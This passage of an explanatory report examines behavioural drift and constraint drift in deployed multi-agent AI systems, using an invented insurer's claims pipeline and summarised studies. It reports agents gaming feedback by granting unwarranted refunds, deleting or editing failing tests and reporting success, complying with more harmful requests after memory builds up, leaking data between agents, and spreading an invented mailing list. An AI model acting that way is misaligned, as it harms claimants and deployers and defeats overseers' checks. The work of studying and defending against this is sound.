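# Behavioural drift and emergent strategies in deployed multi-agent AI systems: indicators, stop conditions and responsibility

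## What a multi-agent deployment is and what can change after release

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more AI agents whose outputs or actions affect one another. An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents, and some have begun to divide such work among several agents. The deployer, the organisation that puts a system to use, normally tests it before release, but its behaviour may change afterwards. Behavioural drift is a lasting change, after release, in how a system responds to the same kind of input. An emergent strategy is a pattern of behaviour that serves some goal and arises from interaction between agents, although nobody specified it and no agent showed it in isolation.

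The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) applies it to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, but notes that others require tool use, planning or some control over the order of steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute for the Australian government, applies it only to components that work in a repeating cycle. This narrower sense suits the study of drift better, because a component that answers once and stops never reacts to the results of its own actions.

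### The parts of an agent

An agent's language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or pay a bill itself. Weber explains that when a task needs a tool, the model writes a call with the right parameters, and the surrounding software, which holds the program code and access credentials, carries it out. The result can then go into the next prompt. Reid and colleagues use "harness" for the software that runs this cycle and "scaffold" for the additional software that connects the model to tools, memory and outside services. Many tools now connect through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that, according to Weber, gives every service the same way to list its functions and specify how to call them.

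In an agent that assesses insurance claims, for example, the harness assembles a prompt from the agent's standing instructions and the claim file. The model responds with a plan (find out what the policy covers) and a call to the policy database. The harness runs the query and adds the result to the prompt. If the result shows that the policy covers burst pipes but not floods, the model may next request the plumber's report instead of proposing a payment. The cycle repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the harness reaches a checkpoint where a person must approve the next action. An agent has more autonomy when there are fewer of these checkpoints.

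The model retains nothing between calls. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn from recurring tasks, describes the model as stateless, with each call starting only from what the harness puts into a prompt of limited size. Continuity therefore has to come from memory. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), short-term memory is usually the context window, the text a model can take in at once, which holds the recent dialogue and the latest results. Longer-term memory is stored outside the model, and the software retrieves notes and records from it when they seem relevant.

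An agent's behaviour can therefore change while the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, stay the same. A new note in the store changes the prompt, and Weber observes that small changes in a prompt's wording can substantially alter its effect.

### Orchestrators, handoffs and principals

Two agents form a system when one can affect the other, whether through a message, a call between programs, or a file that both read and write. Reid and colleagues count every running copy of an agent as a separate agent because each copy works from its own context. For example, ten copies of one assessment agent share the same instructions, but each has a different history of claims and results in its context.

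An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task into parts and gives them to other agents, called sub-agents. A handoff is the transfer of a task, with its information and permissions, from one agent to another. The handoff can use free text or a fixed set of fields. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a claims agent passes on a claim number, policy number, incident date, amount and list of documents instead of a paragraph describing the claim. Software can find missing information more easily in a form than in a paragraph. Permissions need the same care, because a sub-agent that only reads documents does not need its orchestrator's authority to order payments.

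An agent's authority comes from its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. All the agents inside one company may have the same principal, but an agent that a customer sends to the company's website acts for the customer.

Orchestration also differs from older automation in how the order of steps is set. In what Weber calls a workflow, developers set the order in advance. A router is slightly more flexible, matching each input to one of several predefined tasks. With an orchestrator, the model's output determines how many calls the system makes and to which agents. This affects safety checks, which are steps that can delay, refuse or escalate an action to prevent harm. A workflow's code can run the check on every case, but under an orchestrator without that hard-coded step, the check runs only if the orchestrator calls for it.

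Some designs have no central controller, and their agents coordinate through shared message boards, votes or auctions. Central control was the norm in 2025, at least in one software platform's published case studies, which Weber cites. Elaborate systems of either type are still uncommon. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found in mid-2026 that few organisations deliberately connect their agents. The main exception was coding tools, which start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Customer-facing systems with several agents mostly used a router to pass a query to one specialist, along with the full original context, and often only one agent was active at a time. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms and did not conduct a survey, so their findings are better evidence that elaborate systems are rare than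 of any percentage.

### An invented claims system

An invented insurer, with invented numbers, illustrates a multi-agent deployment. It has gone a step further than most of the firms in those consultations and runs five kinds of agent. An intake agent turns the claimant's documents into a structured record. An assessment agent compares the record with the policy and proposes an amount. A fraud-check agent looks for signs of deception in the claim and in earlier ones, and a payment agent orders the bank transfer. An orchestrator receives each claim and passes it from one agent to the next. The agents keep notes that later runs can read. Parts of this example have real counterparts. Reid and colleagues mention Nemo, which assesses, verifies and resolves simple claims within set procedures at the insurer Allianz.

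| Quantity in the invented system | Value at release |
|---|---|
| Claims per day | 1,000 |
| Processing time per claim, with every step | 10 minutes |
| Part of that time that the fraud check takes | 6 minutes |
| Claims that go to payment without a fraud check | 1% (10 a day) |
| Fraudulent claims | 2% (20 a day) |
| Average value of a fraudulent claim | 5,000 euros |
| Share of fraudulent claims that a completed check catches | 80% |

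If each claim takes 10 minutes, 1,000 claims a day need about 167 hours of processing. A system running around the clock would therefore have about seven claims in progress at any moment, which requires several copies of the agents running at once.

This insurer receives 20 fraudulent claims a day, worth 100,000 euros in total. If every claim went through the fraud check, the system would stop 16 of them and pay out 20,000 euros on the other 4. Each skipped check adds an expected loss of 80 euros (a 2% chance that the claim is fraudulent, times an 80% chance that the check would have caught it, times 5,000 euros). Skipping ten checks a day, or 1% of claims, therefore raises the expected daily loss to 20,800 euros if the orchestrator skips honest and fraudulent claims equally often. If the skipped claims were disproportionately fraudulent, the loss would be higher.

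The insurer uses the figures recorded at release as a baseline for comparing later behaviour. Those figures already include some skipped checks, so a single unchecked claim is not evidence that anything has changed.

### What a test covers, and what can change afterwards

Before release, the insurer can run the whole system in a sandbox, a closed environment where the agents work on trial claims and the payment agent moves no real money. Tiberio Caetano, chief scientist of the Gradient Institute, gives the reason for testing the agents together: "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents." Reid and colleagues advise testers to assemble all the agents as they will be deployed, with their tools and infrastructure, and let them interact over many rounds. Testers begin with few agents and a narrow range of actions and widen both as confidence grows. Australia's Department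 of Industry, Science and Resources, presenting an earlier Gradient Institute report, describes a progression from controlled simulations to monitored pilot programmes.

Even a thorough sandbox test describes one configuration at one time, under conditions that only approximate real use. Its results are also only a sample of the system's possible outputs. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, point out that AI systems typically give varying outputs under the same input conditions. The claims system would therefore show some variation even if neither it nor its surroundings changed, and in practice several things do change.

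The model may change. According to Weber, an agent's instructions and tools define its job, and the model that processes them is in principle interchangeable. Some chat products already run several models behind one interface and use a router to select among them at each turn. An insurer that rents its model from a supplier may therefore end up running its old instructions on a new version.

Stored memory grows with use. Suppose the assessment agent saves a note that one repair firm's invoices are always in order. The note then enters the prompt for later claims from that firm, and the agent examines them less closely, even though its instructions and model have not changed.

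A tool can change while its name stays the same. An agent may call a vehicle-price service the same way in May as in January but receive figures from a different source. Agents also now build many of the tools. Reid and colleagues cite work from the UK's AI Security Institute in which signs of AI authorship among tools on Model Context Protocol servers rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

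An employee can decide to change the workflow, for example by adding an agent for travel claims at the insurer. The workflow can also change without anyone deciding to change it, because an orchestrator sets the sequence of steps as it runs, and some systems write the prompts for their own sub-agents.

Inputs change with the weather, the season and the habits of claimants. A hailstorm that triples the number of car claims will raise the day's payments even if the system treats each claim as before. That increase is not drift by the definition above. The system has drifted if it afterwards treats an ordinary claim differently, for example because the orchestrator began to skip checks during the rush and kept doing so.

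Lastly, the other agents change. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a few competitors. Six months later, it may face dozens of agents from many providers, competing for the same scarce slots with strategies that have since adapted. On a smaller scale, if the intake agent in the claims system starts to write shorter summaries, the fraud-check agent has less information to work with.

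Some of these changes are easier for the insurer to notice than others. A change log can include a new model version if the supplier announces it, and an added agent if the insurer records it. The insurer can trace notes in memory and gradual adjustments between agents only if someone has arranged to log them.

### Three settings, and how far a deployer's reach extends

How much a deployer can observe or correct changes after release depends on who governs the agents that its own agents interact with. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum level of governance that any two interacting agents share.

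Under singular governance, one organisation sets the objectives and permissions of every agent and controls the channels between them. It can log each action and handoff, test the complete system, and restore an earlier state. It can also shut the agents down, provided that the stop signal reaches the sub-agents. Even with full access, the organisation may still not understand what the agents did, because the record of why a claim was paid is spread across the contexts of several agents, and the agents can act faster than reviewers can read. If a vendor runs the underlying model, Reid and colleagues treat the vendor and the organisation as joint deployers of one agent, so part of the control still lies outside the organisation.

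Governance becomes federated when several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. Each organisation can inspect and alter its own agents but has no access to the others' instructions, memory or logs. How much it can learn about the whole system depends on whether the agreement provides for measures such as common identifiers, joint tests or monitoring across all participants. Agents can misread each other even when they share a message format. In one of the report's examples, a buyer's agent orders a quantity of 18 for delivery on 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 18 bags of coffee on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads 18 crates on 3 July. Neither company could find the mistake from its own logs alone, and once the supplier has shipped the goods, the buyer cannot reverse the order by itself. To change the rules, a deployer must persuade the other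 participants or the platform that mediates between them.

In open environments, no single authority governs all the agents. A deployer may not know whose agent it is dealing with, or whether the other party is an agent at all. It sees only its own agents and what others send. It can restrict what its agents may do, limit how often they act, and treat every incoming message as untrusted, but it cannot halt or repair anyone else's agent. It can also adopt voluntary standards for identity and reputation, though these bind only those who join, and Reid and colleagues judge the infrastructure behind them largely immature. Responsibility for harm becomes harder to assign with each step away from the first setting.

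Reid and colleagues hold that an organisation enters a setting through its own deployment decisions, but their warning about customer-facing systems suggests that it can also enter one without making such a decision. The invented insurer governs all five kinds of agent and would place itself in the first setting. But if a claimant has a personal AI assistant fill in the form and answer follow-up questions, an agent with a different principal has joined the system. If the claimant has logged in and can be trusted to follow the insurer's terms of use, the arrangement resembles federated governance, with the insurer setting the rules. If the insurer knows nothing about the sender, its intake agent is working in an open environment, even though none of the insurer's own software has changed since the sandbox test.

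## How a single agent's behaviour drifts

We can define behavioural drift exactly using probabilities. P₀(a|x) is the probability that the system takes action a on input x at release, and Pₜ(a|x) is the same probability at a later time t. The system has drifted if the two differ for some action and input, and the difference persists in repeated tests. In the invented claims system, x might be an ordinary claim for a burst pipe, and a might be the decision to pay it without a fraud check. If the orchestrator treats all kinds of claim alike, P₀(a|x) is 1%.

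Even if this rate stays at 1%, the number of skipped checks will vary at random from day to day, so seven on Monday and 13 on Tuesday would not be unusual.

A rush of claims after a hailstorm also raises the number of skipped checks without changing the rate. A change in the mix of claims is harder to spot. Suppose the orchestrator had always skipped the check more often on small claims. A month with many small claims would then raise the overall rate, even though the orchestrator treated each claim as it would have before. The insurer has to compare the rate for small claims now with the rate for small claims at release.

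A fault present at release is not drift either, however serious. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in several roles, including sales agent. Before the agents had memory to learn from, ten of the 11 models already gave unsafe responses in 40% to 80% of the sales cases. One of them, GLM-4.7, went from 80% to 100% once it had a memory. Only that 20-point rise is drift, but someone who saw just the final figure would attribute the full 100% to the memory.

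### Three hard cases

A vendor can replace the model behind a service without changing the service's name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares answers to the same questions from the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. On 1,000 questions about whether a number is prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's answers also shrank from an average of 638 characters to about 4. The March version followed the prompt's instruction to think step by step, while the June version gave only an answer.

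Critics objected that the study mistook a change of style for a loss of ability, and its own figures give them considerable support. Half of the numbers were prime, and the June version answered "composite" almost every time, which gets about half of such a set right regardless of ability. Without the instruction to reason in steps, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. Most of the 33-point gap therefore arose because the March version worked through the steps when instructed and the June version did not. Chen and colleagues give this as part of the explanation. They also picked tasks on which change was easy to see. By their account, *ChatLog* (2023), which tracked ChatGPT's responses daily and monthly on 21 benchmarks, found mostly shifts below 5%.

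The objection matters for the remedy, since a new prompt may restore an ability that the model still has, but the change counts as drift either way. A shorter answer to the same question is a change in Pₜ(a|x), and it can break software that expects the old format. The definition of drift does not depend on the cause, so a system that behaves differently from when the deployer tested it has drifted, even if the vendor only replaced one fixed model with another.

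An agent that improves has also drifted. Liu and colleagues let agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An OpenClaw agent keeps its core instructions in a file that it can rewrite. The researchers gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested each with 30 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in web pages to hijack an agent. The attacks succeeded less often against all four models, and the success rate for the weakest fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. For two of the models, the improvement was only one case out of 30. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the unusual amount of discussion about security on Moltbook, where 34 of the 100 most popular posts discussed safety awareness. The agents might have changed differently on a forum where other topics were popular.

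Deployers have reason to retest an agent even when it seems to be improving. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), a study of agents that keep what they learn, found that average performance can rise while a few lines of development get much worse. Stricter rules for accepting updates cut harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the share of improvements the agents missed rose from 0% to 16.5%.

The definition has most trouble with an agent whose weights never change but whose memory grows. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write such an agent's output as

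y = π([x; M(x)])

where x is the new task, M(x) is the set of stored notes that the software retrieves for it, and π is the model with its weights fixed. If "input" meant the whole prompt, the agent could never drift, because π responds to the same prompt in the same way for ever. But a claimant sends only x, and the insurer tested the system on x. The input therefore has to mean the task as it arrives from outside, and the memory has to count as part of the system. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) makes a compatible distinction, treating an agent's persistent state and its model's parameters as separate places in which a change can last.

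Zhao and colleagues found that storing harmless notes in memory can make an agent less safe. Agents built on seven models completed ordinary web and household tasks, stored what they learned, and then received harmful requests. All seven carried out more of the harmful requests than before, on all three benchmarks. On one set of browser tasks, the rate rose from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 48% to 61% for DeepSeek-V3.2. This counts as drift rather than a temporary disturbance because, when the agents kept learning as they worked, the rate rose early and no model returned to its starting level.

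To test whether a longer prompt alone could cause the same effect, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of equal length. GPT-4o's score had risen from 37% to 51% with the notes, but it was 38% with the extra instructions. *MemEvoBench* (2026) also reports that unsafe behaviour dropped substantially without the accumulated memory. A deployer can use the same comparison to check whether memory is the cause.

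Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which the notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the notes described how to complete a task but not when to leave one alone. Retrieving more of these notes made the agents even less safe. Notes about past refusals reduced the harm, but the agents also began to refuse harmless requests.

### Four ways an agent changes itself

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as an agent tries to improve itself. They describe the agent after i tasks as a bundle of four components, θᵢ = (model, memory, tools, workflow), and write the update as

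θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

Here τᵢ is the record of what the agent did on the task, and rᵢ is the feedback, which may come from a user, a program or the agent's own review. The function f may alter any of the four components. Its designer chooses it to make the total utility Σ u(τᵢ, rᵢ) as large as possible, and u normally measures how well the agent performs. An update that earns better ratings and weakens the agent's refusals therefore counts as a success. (A vendor's silent update falls outside this rule, since it does not come from the agent's own experience.)

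The model itself changes if the agent trains on its own output. Shao and colleagues examined Absolute-Zero, a method in which a single model invents coding problems, solves them and learns from whether the solutions run. Every model trained this way became less safe on the standard tests of harmful requests. Safety declined gradually over a 200-step run, measured every ten steps, although the training problems contained nothing openly harmful. Further safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before the self-training. SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer and practises on tasks suited to its current level, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

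An insurer that rents its model will rarely train it, but its agents do keep notes. To test the memory pathway, Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, SE-Agent, work through 50 software problems three times and write down strategies as it went. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. The agent refused 99.4% of them without the strategies in its prompt and 54.4% with them. The share of harmful requests it fulfilled, known as the attack success rate, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, it neither refused nor fully succeeded in the remaining quarter of cases.

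Part of the change may come from the wording of the second prompt, which, unlike the first, told the agent to use its strategies and memories to complete the task. When a softer wording said that the memories were for reference only and that the agent had to decide for itself, refusals rose back to 66.9%, which still leaves a gap of more than 30 points. The padding test by Zhao and colleagues makes it more likely that the content of the notes accounts for much of that gap.

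An agent with memory can also learn to repeat whatever earned good feedback. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds, with other agents playing the customer and rating each response. Its behaviour on ten test questions was stable until round 60 and then suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, a few rounds earlier it had received a high rating for granting a refund that the customer had no good claim to. From then on it treated refunds as the way to a high rating and offered them to people who had not asked. In a medical case, where the notes in memory favoured calming the patient, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply.

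An assessment agent at the invented insurer could drift in the same way without any tampering if claimants rated it, because a full payment pleases honest and dishonest claimants alike. *MemEvoBench* likewise finds that biased user feedback can make an agent's memory unsafe, both in its own simplified memory system and in a more realistic one.

Shao and colleagues wrote the memories by hand for most of their figures on this effect. Each of 40 cases, in sales, service, medicine and finance, gave the agent three past successes, three past failures and a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5, chose the action with the best record even though it went against someone's real interests. They never did so without the memories. This shows that an agent will follow a bad lesson if its memory holds one. It doesn't show how often real work would produce such a lesson,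 and the refund simulation is weak evidence on that.

Tools are the third component. An agent may write a small program for one job, save it and use it again where it is no longer safe. Shao and colleagues built 25 pairs of tasks to test for this. In one pair, the agent unpacks a harmless archive, then has to unpack another that might contain a file path designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. Sometimes the saved tool was flawed, and sometimes the agent skipped a check before using a sound one. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that agents can come to reuse old work wrongly even when nobody has poisoned their memory and their prompts require them to respect authorisation.

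In a second tool test, researchers inserted malicious code into software from the internet, and agents had to decide whether to adopt the software. The best of six models refused 7.28% of 371 samples. That is alarming, but it is weak evidence of drift, because the agent would have failed the same test on its first day. Only the number of times it downloads something changes over time.

Shao and colleagues tested the workflow using AFlow, a program that rearranges an agent system's steps and keeps the arrangement that performs best. After 20 rounds of tuning on ordinary coding problems, the system's refusal rate on malicious requests had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%, and attack success had risen from 54.4% to 83.1%. The new workflow, which looked harmless, wrote three drafts and combined them into one answer. The combining step favoured the most detailed draft, and refusals contain little detail.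 If each draft independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and one compliant draft were enough to decide the answer, the system would refuse only 4.8% of requests. Drafts from one model are seldom independent, so the close match with 5.6% may be partly luck.

All these results come from benchmark tasks and from models of 2025 or earlier, and language models judged many of the responses. Shao and colleagues ask for larger tests in realistic settings. Liu and colleagues have since repeated the memory and tool tests with models available by the end of January 2026. Some of the same researchers worked on both papers and the design is much the same, so this is more an update than an independent check. The memory test again had 40 cases, ten for each kind of work. Four of the 11 models show the range of results:

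| Unsafe responses without → with memory | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% → 90% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 20% |
| Grok 4 | 40% → 70% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 70% | 10% → 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (with reasoning) | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Newer models still had the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only one of the 11 models that the memories did not affect, but it became less safe in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. In the tool-reuse test, 40% of its cases ended unsafely, compared with 24% for GPT-5.2 and 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. With the malicious software, all 11 models failed in at least 82% of cases.

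Warnings in the prompt worked much better for some models and tasks than for others. With a safety reminder, Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate on malicious software dropped from 95% to under 3%, while Doubao's dropped only from 88% to 83%. In the memory test, a warning cut GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses from 100% to zero in sales but left it at 100% in service. A deployer that relies on such a warning would have to test it separately for each model and each kind of work.

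### Losing the goal during a long task

An agent can also move away from its goal within a single task, as its context fills up with results, messages and its own earlier decisions. Researchers call this goal drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as a temporary subgoal replacing the overall goal, for example when an agent keeps searching a topic after it has found what it needs. A checking agent may reject work that is good enough. In the claims system, a fraud-check agent might keep asking for receipts on a claim it has no reason to doubt. Goal drift need not last, since the context disappears when the task ends. It becomes behavioural drift in the full sense if the agent saves its mistaken conclusions and reads them next time.

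Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, measured it in a stock-trading simulation. The agent's instructions told it to maximise profit, while emails from stakeholders pressed it to invest in companies with low emissions. The researchers scored each step as

GDₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that do not) / total budget

An agent that invests everything as instructed scores 0, one that splits its investment evenly scores 0.5, and one that invests everything in the other goal scores 1. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model in the test, drifted. The newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, stayed at or very near 0 for all 30 steps.

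The researchers then let the newer models take over a simulation in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, which had kept to the goal on their own, continued in the wrong direction. Models that reason before answering did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. A release test in which every agent starts with an empty context would have missed this weakness, because all the newer models would have passed. The same could happen at the insurer if one copy of the assessment agent took over a half-finished claim from another, although rules are also lost at handoffs for other reasons.

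Several of the models that failed seemed to have identified the goal correctly. In a variant where the agent had to favour low emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit, most put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell their old holdings. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) argues that a single drift score hides at least two different failures. An agent may lose the intention, or keep it but lose track of which object it applies to. Some apparent drift also comes from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini fell short when the prompt did not specify that the whole budget, including old holdings, had to serve the goal, but not when the prompt made this clear.

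Menon and colleagues found little connection between how reliably a model puts its deployer's instructions above a user's and how well it resists drift. Qwen3-235B was among the better models at following the deployer when deployer and user instructions openly conflicted, but among the worst at recovering from another agent's drift.

The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first in the queue while messages and patient deaths put pressure on it to treat the sickest first, most models recovered from the inherited drift. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for error than managing a portfolio. They ran each trading experiment only ten times and each emergency-room experiment five times, and results often differed between runs of the same model. Unlike most claims files, both simulations offered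 a choice between two goals, with a fairly clear right answer at every step.

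## How rules and shared beliefs drift between agents

A system of several agents can drift even if each agent reasons soundly from what it receives. Suppose the invented insurer has a rule that the payment agent may pay a claim only once the fraud check is complete. The assessment agent reports that a claim is "clear", meaning that the policy covers the damage. The orchestrator shortens this to "cleared, please pay". The payment agent takes the message to mean that the fraud check is complete and orders the transfer. The rule did not stop the payment, even though it was still in the orchestrator's instructions and no agent decided to ignore it.

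Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, use the term "constraint drift" for a safety rule's loss of force as work passes through memory, delegation, messages and tools, even though the rule may still be written down. In their account, a rule has force over an action only if four conditions are met. Its current version must be available at the point of action. It must be attached to the authority behind the action, so that an agent that receives a permission also receives its limits. Someone or something must be able to check the rule against what the action really does. The records must let a reviewer work out afterwards why the system allowed the action.

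In the insurer's case, the rule was unavailable to the payment agent because it never reached that agent's prompt. If the log contains only the transfer, a reviewer also cannot reconstruct the reason for it.

Agents can easily lose rules because rules are written as text, which agents summarise and reword at every step. If each summary had a 95% chance of keeping a given rule, the rule would still be there after five successive summaries only about 77% of the time.

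### Where a rule gets lost

Li and colleagues distinguish five modes of constraint drift and illustrate them with a coding assistant working on a private repository. In one mode, memory drift, a summary or stored note drops or blurs the rule. For example, "Do not delete outside auth", where auth is the folder with the login code, becomes "clean up irrelevant files". In another, authority drift, a permission widens as agents delegate, and a sub-agent permitted to inspect files ends up editing the production configuration.

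Information-flow drift occurs when sensitive content enters a channel where it does not belong, such as an API key (a password that programs use) in a message between two agents. In accountability drift, the log may show that an agent deleted a file but not who authorised the deletion or on what evidence. Utility-induced drift comes from the pressure to succeed at the task, as when an agent deletes a failing test and then reports success.

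These examples are illustrations, not incidents that Li and colleagues observed. The modes can overlap. For example, the blurred instruction to clean up files could lead an agent to delete the test, and a thin log could then leave out the reason. The classification is most useful after a failure, when a deployer wants to find the step where the rule stopped working. It also distinguishes constraint drift from prompt injection, because none of the five modes requires an attacker.

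### The AgentLeak replay

Li and colleagues tested the information-flow and accountability modes on AgentLeak, a benchmark for privacy leaks in multi-agent systems. They used 4,979 recorded runs from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, each covering the final output, the messages between agents and the writes to shared memory. They replayed the runs first with no defence, then with a filter on the final output, and then with a check on all three channels. The three-channel check compared each item with a disclosure policy, removed forbidden content and logged the decision.

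| Share of runs with a leak | Final output | Messages between agents | Shared memory | Any channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.9% |
| Filter on final output | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| Check on all three channels | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

A deployer who read only the filtered answers would find a leak in about one run in 35, although more than two thirds of the runs leaked somewhere inside the system. This gap is more informative than the comparison between the defences. The two figures of 68.8% were bound to be identical, because a filter that never touches internal messages cannot change them in a recorded run.

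The recorded agents also could not react to changed messages, whereas a live agent that receives a message with half its content removed might ask for the missing part or guess it. The replay counts leaks but does not show that a rule once held and then weakened, so it is better evidence of where to look for constraint drift than of how often it happens.

A check that removes too much makes the system useless. In a second replay, Li and colleagues compared several policies on runs set aside for testing. The strictest policy let no forbidden information through but also removed everything the final answer was allowed to contain. A more selective policy kept all the permitted information and limited forbidden exposure to 1.7%.

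### Keeping rules as signed state

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose, Constraint State Governance, moves the rules out of the conversation and into the surrounding software. Each safety-critical rule becomes a record:

ρ = Sign(identifier, H(text), test, scope, priority, expiry, version)

H(text) is a hash of the rule's text, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the wording. The test is code that checks whether an action complies with the rule. The signature proves that the record comes from the governing software and that no agent has rewritten it.

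The software also keeps a list of each agent's permissions, the remaining budgets, the labels on sensitive data and any permissions that someone has withdrawn. It computes a fingerprint of this whole state, signs it and gives it to the agents. When an agent proposes a critical action, the software goes through a fixed sequence:

1. It compares the agent's copy of the fingerprint with the current one. An agent that missed a new rule at a handoff cannot act until it has the current state.
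2. It confirms that the agent holds a valid permission.
3. It works out the action's effects, such as what the action would read, delete or disclose.
4. It tests those effects against the permission, the data labels and every active rule, and looks for the required evidence.
5. It runs or blocks the action and records the decision in a chained log, where a later change to one entry would show.

At the insurer, the test for a payment could check whether the fraud-check agent has filed a completed result for that claim, so the orchestrator's wording would no longer matter. The ten claims a day that reached payment unchecked at release would stop at the bank transfer until someone ran the check. This would add an hour of processing a day and save an expected 800 euros.

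Li and colleagues also guarantee that every critical action that takes place has satisfied the rules, provided that nobody can forge signatures or hashes, every critical action passes through the software, and each test correctly judges the action's effects. Signatures and hashes are mature technology, but ensuring that the tests judge effects correctly is much harder.

Some effects of an agent's actions are easy to identify from the command. The command "rm tests/test_auth.py" deletes a test file, and a rule against deleting tests will catch it. But an agent can instead edit the test so that it always passes. This does not break the rule, although the test no longer detects faults. The effects of a command that starts a script are even harder to identify, because they depend on what the script contains, and no general method can work out in advance everything that an arbitrary program will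 do. The effect of a message depends on its meaning. For example, a note that a patient needs insulin before surgery discloses that the patient has diabetes, even if it never uses the word.

The insurer's payment rule has a similar gap. Software can read the exact amount and recipient of a transfer and detect that a fraud check has finished, but it can't determine from this whether the check was any good. If the intake agent's summaries have become too short to reveal anything suspicious, each check will still finish and satisfy the rule, but more fraud will get through.

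Li and colleagues accept that the software can miss side effects and that labels can be incomplete. When an effect is uncertain, they say the software should try the action in a sandbox, ask for a repair or escalate to a person. This is sensible, but how much work the scheme adds depends on how often effects are uncertain. Using another language model to interpret the effects would reduce the work for people, but that model's mistakes would affect the check. The scheme therefore suits payments, deletions and permission changes better than free text. Some instructions, such as "be careful with this data", may never be turned into a test, and Li and colleagues leave those to written policy and human review.

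The replay tried only a reduced version, without delegated permissions or live agents, so the complete design remains a proposal.

### An invented list becomes a fact

Agents pass each other factual claims as well as rules, and a signature can show where a claim came from but not whether it is true. AI Village, a project run by AI Digest, gives several agents their own computers, a shared chat and a long-term goal. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, one such goal started on 15 May 2025.

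According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told the agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the story the agents were promoting. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, even though several humans repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents themselves and the project's help desk. The agents eventually accepted that there was nothing to find.

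The first steps show how a false claim can gain support without further invention. An agent that finds an empty file with "Export-93" in its name could reasonably think that 93 contacts have gone missing. AI Digest observed that the other agents tended to take statements at face value and save these new "facts" to memory. Each note then looked like further evidence, although they all came from one remark by o3.

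Sound reasoning explains less of the agents' later behaviour, because they kept searching after humans had corrected them and given them better evidence than their own notes. This is one episode involving models from 2025, described by the people who ran the project. AI Digest also reports the opposite problem in the same project, where Gemini 2.5 Pro emailed a usable image to all the other agents and they ignored it. AI Digest does not claim to know why groups of agents take up some information and not other information.

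An insurer could get the same result from small changes in wording, without any agent inventing a fact. The intake agent writes that a claimant "mentions a police report". The assessment agent notes "police report available", and the fraud-check agent reads this and counts the report in the claimant's favour, although nobody has opened one. If each note had to include its source, the fraud-check agent could see that all three agents are relying on one sentence from the claimant.

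### Conventions that form by chance

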